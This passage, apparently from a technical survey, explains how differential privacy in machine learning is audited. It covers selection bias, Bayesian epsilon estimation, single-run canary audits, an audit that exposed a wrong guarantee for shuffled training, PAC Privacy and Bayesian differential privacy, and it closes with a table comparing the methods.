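Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect on simulated scores for which they knew the true value. A bound with 95 percent confidence should exceed the true value in at most 5 percent of audits. When the best threshold was chosen afterwards, it did so in up to 19.4 percent. For μ = 2, the rate rose from 1.8 percent with 100 scores of each kind to 19.4 percent with 10,000, even though the bounds moved closer to the true value.

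They also recalculated published audits with valid methods. Among the audits that had used the invalid method, the average lower bounds fell by 5 to 93 percent. The largest reduction, from 0.54 to 0.04, was for a network trained with a proven ε of 1. For the same audit at ε = 16, the bound fell from 14.1 to 12.0. Part of each reduction occurs because the valid methods are cautious. Their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5 percent of simulated audits, when 5 percent would have been acceptable.

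The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold in advance, but a tester can also choose it on one part of the scores and calculate the bound on the rest. As a default, Dorseuil and colleagues recommend splitting the scores into five parts. The tester chooses the threshold on one part, calculates the bound on the other four, and repeats this for each part. Each bound is calculated at 99 percent confidence so that all five hold together at 95 percent, and the tester reports the largest. Picking the best of several valid methods after seeing the results would bring the bias back.

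### Estimating ε with fewer models

Clopper–Pearson intervals treat the two error rates separately and assume that both could be at their worst at once, which is unlikely. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues instead calculate a joint posterior distribution for the two rates in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022). For any ε, they add up the posterior probability of all pairs of error rates that ε allows. This gives a distribution for ε, from which they take an interval.

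Suppose a test flags 65 of 100 models trained with the canary and 25 of 100 trained without it. The 90 percent interval for ε is 0.30 to 1.49 when computed from separate intervals for the two rates, and 0.52 to 1.27 when computed from the joint posterior.

The experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. With 1,000 models per setting, the intervals were 34 to 40 percent narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals wherever those were finite. In a simulation of an attack that is right 60 percent of the time, estimating ε to within 0.15 took just over 500 models instead of about 1,500.

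When the attack cannot tell members from non-members, however, the prior largely determines the interval. In two of their tests, the attack labelled all 1,000 records as members. This gives no information about ε, yet the 90 percent intervals ran from about 0.1 to about 6. An ε of zero requires TPR and FPR to be almost exactly equal, which the prior gives almost no probability, so a lower end slightly above zero is not evidence of a leak.

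They also save computation by drawing several samples from each model. The tester prepares m pairs of records, adds one randomly chosen record from each pair to the training data, trains once, and then guesses which record from each pair was added. With m = 100, ten models provide 1,000 samples. Samples from the same model are not independent, so the researchers compared the results with those from 1,000 separate models. In total they trained 6,666 models, which took about 10,000 GPU hours.

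For models trained with differential privacy, the results mostly agreed, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut can reduce the number of models by two orders of magnitude. But the attacks on these models did little better than guessing, even with 1,000 separate models. In one setting, the test flagged 36 percent of members and 37 percent of non-members. Because neither experiment found a leak, their agreement does not show that the shortcut would detect a real one.

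The shortcut did worse on the unprotected models, which provide a better test. For the most exposed CIFAR-10 images, using separate models gave a leakage interval of 3.3 to 5.2, while the shortcut, with ten samples per model, gave 0.015 to 0.36 and so missed nearly all of the leakage.

### When the attack may not be the strongest

The upper end of a Bayesian interval limits ε only if the tester used the strongest attack on the most exposed record. If ε is at most 3, every attack's error rates must be compatible with ε = 3, but a weak attack's error rates can be compatible with ε = 3 even when the true ε is 10.

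Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks*, drop this assumption. They introduce an attack strength s between 0 and 1, where 1 is the strongest possible, and estimate s and ε together from several attacks. In a simulated attack with both error rates at 40 percent, the interval for ε was narrow when they fixed s at 0.9 or above and much wider when they fixed it lower.

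Their main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose 20 combinations of a 999-image dataset and one extra image, and trained 100 models with the extra image and 100 without it for each combination. To save computation, each model also served as a reference model for attacks on the others. The results were:

| Starting parameters | Standard deviation of noise added to the final model | 90% interval for ε |
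|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 5.5 to 10.5 |
| Random | 0 | 5.0 to 10.0 |
| Random | 0.01 | 4.6 to 9.6 |
| Random | 0.05 | 2.8 to 7.7 |
| Random | 0.1 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

The intervals fall as noise increases, as expected, but their upper ends depend on assumptions. In the first row, only the mini-batches are random. Two datasets that differ in one image will almost never produce exactly the same parameters, so the true ε is infinite. The estimate stops near 10 partly because the prior gives values above 10 a probability of only about 0.2 percent. The model also assumes that attacks of a given strength are spread evenly over a band of possible error rates, and nobody can check this for untried attacks. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore give a more cautious estimate than one that sets s to 1, but not a certified upper limit.

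### Audits with a single training run

Training a large model even a few hundred times takes too much compute. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit a model with one training run. The tester prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains a single model. The tester then guesses which canaries were included and can abstain when unsure.

Under pure ε-differential privacy, a guess about a canary is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), even if the guesser knows which other canaries were included. The number of correct guesses is therefore unlikely to exceed what a binomial distribution with that probability would produce. With 95 percent confidence, ε is at least 0.96 if 80 of 100 guesses are right, and at least 5.8 if 1,000 of 1,000 are right. Canaries can thus replace separately trained models as the samples, but the number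 of canaries still limits how large a lower bound on ε the test can certify.

Training many models on the same pair of datasets can eventually reveal the true ε, given the best canary and attack. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that a single run often cannot, however many canaries it includes. They illustrate this with three procedures whose true ε is infinite:

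- One procedure publishes a single randomly chosen record. The tester learns nothing about the other canaries, so with many guesses the accuracy approaches 50 percent.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best average accuracy is 50 percent plus p/2, because a single run will probably show nothing.
- The last publishes only whether an odd or even number of canaries was included. Someone who knows about all the others can work out the remaining one, but the tester does not know about any of them.

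The last problem, called interference, matters most for private training, because each step adds up the gradients of many records. Keinan and colleagues audited such training with a true ε of 2 and gave the attacker full access to every step. When each canary affected a different parameter, the average certified bound was 0.49. With eight canaries per parameter, the gain from extra guesses outweighed the extra interference, and the bound rose to 0.62, still less than a third of the true value.

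Telling the guesser the right answer after each guess reduces interference between canaries. If a release shows that two of three canaries were included, and the guesser learns that the first two were, it can infer that the third was left out. The bound provably remains valid, and in a simplified one-step version of private training it kept improving as more canaries were added.

Other researchers have tried to extract more information from each run. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the numerical signal for each canary instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess, and use the fact that the normalized sum of many signals approaches a bell curve. This raises the lower bounds on leakage when the tester can see every step. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin flips as a message and the model as a noisy channel, and reports tighter bounds with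 up to ten times fewer observations.

Selection bias affects single-run audits too, because testers often choose the number of guesses after seeing which number gives the best bound. For an image classifier with 5,000 canaries and a proven ε of 8, Dorseuil and colleagues found that correcting for this bias lowered the average bound from 3.57 to about 3.1. A single-run audit can expose a serious error with little compute, but a low result is weak evidence of privacy, especially for the worst record or the rarest model.

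### A wrong guarantee that an audit exposed

A lower bound on leakage is most useful when it exceeds an upper bound that someone claims to have proved. The usual proof for private training assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each mini-batch independently with a small probability. If that probability is 1 percent and training takes 100 steps, a record has a 37 percent chance of never being used, and this uncertainty helps hide it. But Poisson sampling is slow and produces mini-batches of varying size. Many developers therefore shuffle the dataset, cut it into equal mini-batches and use every record exactly once per pass, but still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

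Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited the shuffled version. Their attacker does not know which mini-batch contains the canary, so it calculates how probable the observed outputs would be if the canary were in each possible mini-batch, and averages the results. It then repeats the calculation without the canary and divides one average by the other to get a likelihood ratio.

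They first simulated the worst case, in which the attacker controls every gradient, so they did not have to train any networks. They tried 101 combinations of settings from two published papers, with 10 million simulated outputs for each. For about two-thirds of the combinations, the measured leakage was substantially higher than the ε for Poisson sampling. The largest gap was for settings that one of the papers had used to fine-tune a language model, where the calculated ε for Poisson sampling was 3.00 and the audit measured 12.73.

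They then trained real models, with an attacker who could insert the canary's gradient and one other gradient per mini-batch. The extra gradients point the opposite way from the canary's, which makes the mini-batch with the canary stand out. For a small network trained on images of clothing with a claimed ε of 1, they measured an ε of 3.46 with mini-batches of 100 records and 0.96 with mini-batches of 1,000. When the attacker could insert only the canary's gradient, they never measured more than the claimed value. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, 10,000 models were enough to show that the claimed ε was wrong, but 1,000 were not.

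Annamalai and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same outputs, so their 95 percent confidence level is not exact, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. In their simulations, the measured values also approached a lower bound that other researchers had derived mathematically, and did not exceed it.

The gap between claimed and measured leakage was larger when the shuffling itself was faulty. Some programs form the mini-batches first and then shuffle only their order, so the same records always stay together. For a claimed ε of 0.1, this raised the measured leakage to 1.00. A search of public code for ordinary, non-private training found about 290 files that did this and about 10,800 that shuffled the records first.

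The audit shows that the reported ε was wrong for these procedures, but it does not establish the correct value. Shuffled training with Gaussian noise may still satisfy differential privacy with a larger ε. Finding that ε requires a proof, because a stronger attack could always raise the measured value.

### Upper limits from PAC Privacy

Training runs can miss rare outputs, so they cannot verify a claimed pure ε for a procedure that nobody has analysed. Methods that give upper bounds avoid this problem by changing the guarantee. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) bounds the attacker's average chance of success and adds noise from a known distribution to the output.

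"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The data are a random draw from a distribution that the attacker knows, and the tester decides what counts as a successful attack, such as identifying a record or reconstructing it to within a certain error. Let q be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the release and s the best chance afterwards. Then

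s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s)/(1 − q) ) ≤ I,

where I is the mutual information between the data and the release, which is the average log-ratio of posterior to prior. A limit on I therefore limits every attack at once:

| Mutual information I | Highest success from a prior of 50% | Highest success from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 22% |
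| 1 | 100% | 36% |

To control I, the tester runs the procedure on many random datasets, measures how much the outputs vary and adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the variation. If the output is a single number that depends only on the data and has variance V, noise of variance σ² gives

I ≤ ½ ln(1 + V/σ²).

For V = 4, the noise needs a standard deviation of 4.3 when the budget I is 0.1, and 14.1 when it is 0.01. *PAC to the Future* (2026), which combines PAC Privacy with cryptographic proofs, gives the general rule that the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget.

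When the output consists of many numbers, the tester can add more noise in the directions where it varies most. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.001 in each of 999 others. For a budget of 0.5, noise fitted to these directions has an expected squared length of 121. Under the same bound, equal noise in every direction would have an expected squared length of about 100,000. Differential privacy usually requires equal noise because it has to allow for datasets that would make the output vary in any direction.

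Neural network training is harder, because it gives different results even on the same data. Here Xiao and Devadas draw two random datasets and train on both with the same random seeds. They pair up the resulting models so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. After repeating this m times, they average the distances, add a safety margin c, and divide by twice the budget to get the noise variance for each parameter. For a confidence level of 1 − γ, the number of repetitions must be at least

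m = 8r⁴ ln(1/γ) / c²,

where r is the greatest length that the output can have. With r = 1, c = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this is about 2,400 pairs of datasets.

That seems feasible for a small model, but the safety margin applies to every parameter. For a network with 13,700 parameters and a budget of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 alone adds noise with an expected squared length of 1,370, while the model has a squared length of at most 1. Reducing this part of the noise to 1 would take about 4.5 billion pairs. The method therefore works better for releases with few numbers, or for procedures whose output depends only on the data. The algorithm for those procedures measures the important directions, but the number of runs it needs also grows with the number of outputs. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) reports less noise and higher accuracy at the same budget.

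The confidence level accounts for random error in the simulations but not for a mistaken data distribution. A tester can avoid that mistake by training on a random half of a fixed pool of records, because the distribution is then known exactly. The guarantee then limits what an attacker who has the whole pool can learn about which records were used. A guarantee about the records' contents would require the tester to know how such records are distributed in the population. An attacker with additional information, such as some of the training records, requires a separate calculation.

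The limit is also an average over datasets and releases. Suppose a dataset contains 50 records, each drawn evenly from 100 possibilities, and a procedure publishes all of them with probability 1 in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. The mutual information is only 0.23, even though the rare release exposes everyone. ξ would be infinite, because that release rules out every other dataset. Like maximum Bayesian privacy, PAC Privacy compares beliefs before and after a release, but it does not limit the worst case.

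### Bayesian differential privacy

*Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning* (Triastcyn and Faltings, 2020) keeps more of the structure of differential privacy. It compares training with and without one record, but treats that record as a random draw from the same distribution as the rest of the data, whereas ordinary differential privacy must hold for every possible record, however unlikely. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the released model in the two cases. The definition requires this loss to stay below ε except with probability δ, taken over both the noise in training and the choice of record.

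During training, the tester samples some records at each step and measures how far each one moves the gradient. In a simple version of the calculation, a record that moves the gradient by a distance Δ contributes e^(Δ²/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The tester averages these contributions over the sampled records, adds a margin for sampling error based on Student's t-distribution, and combines the results from all steps into a value of ε for the chosen δ. Typical records often move the gradient much less than the permitted maximum, so this ε can be far below the ordinary ε.

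The sampled average is the weak point because the quantity being averaged grows so quickly with distance. Suppose σ = 1, and 9,999 of every 10,000 records move the gradient by 0.1 while the remaining one moves it by 5. The value is 1.01 for a typical record and about 72 billion for the rare one, so the true average is about 7.2 million. A tester who samples 1,000 records will miss the rare kind about 90 percent of the time. All the sampled values are then equal, so the tester reports an average of 1.01 with an estimated sampling error of zero. Limiting the length of each gradient reduces the problem by capping the largest value.

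A guarantee based on average leakage would protect unusual people less than others, even if the average were estimated perfectly. A patient with a rare disease may fall within the small probability δ for which the definition allows the guarantee to fail, and a record from outside the assumed distribution has no guarantee. Such records are often the easiest to detect with membership tests.

| Method | Runs needed | What it bounds | Main assumptions |
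|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reconstructions (ξ̂) | One model and many attacks | Nothing certified | Success rates equal posteriors, and the tested model is the worst |
| Audit with many models | 500 with the canary and 500 without, for a ceiling of 4.9 | ε from below | Independent runs and a valid choice of threshold; none about the data |
| Joint posterior for ε | About a third as many as Clopper–Pearson in one simulation | A probable range for ε, as seen by one attack | A prior for the error rates; the upper end also needs the strongest attack |
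| Joint estimate of ε and attack strength | 4,000 models per training method on MNIST | A probable range for ε | Priors for ε and strength, and an assumed spread of error rates |
| Single-run audit | One model with many canaries | ε from below, often loosely | Independent coin flips for the canaries and a number of guesses chosen validly |
| PAC Privacy | Thousands or more, depending on the margin | Average attack success from above | Known data distribution, output of limited length and added noise |
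| Bayesian differential privacy | One training run with sampled gradients | Privacy loss from above, except with probability δ | Records from one distribution, and no rare, costly records missing from the sample |
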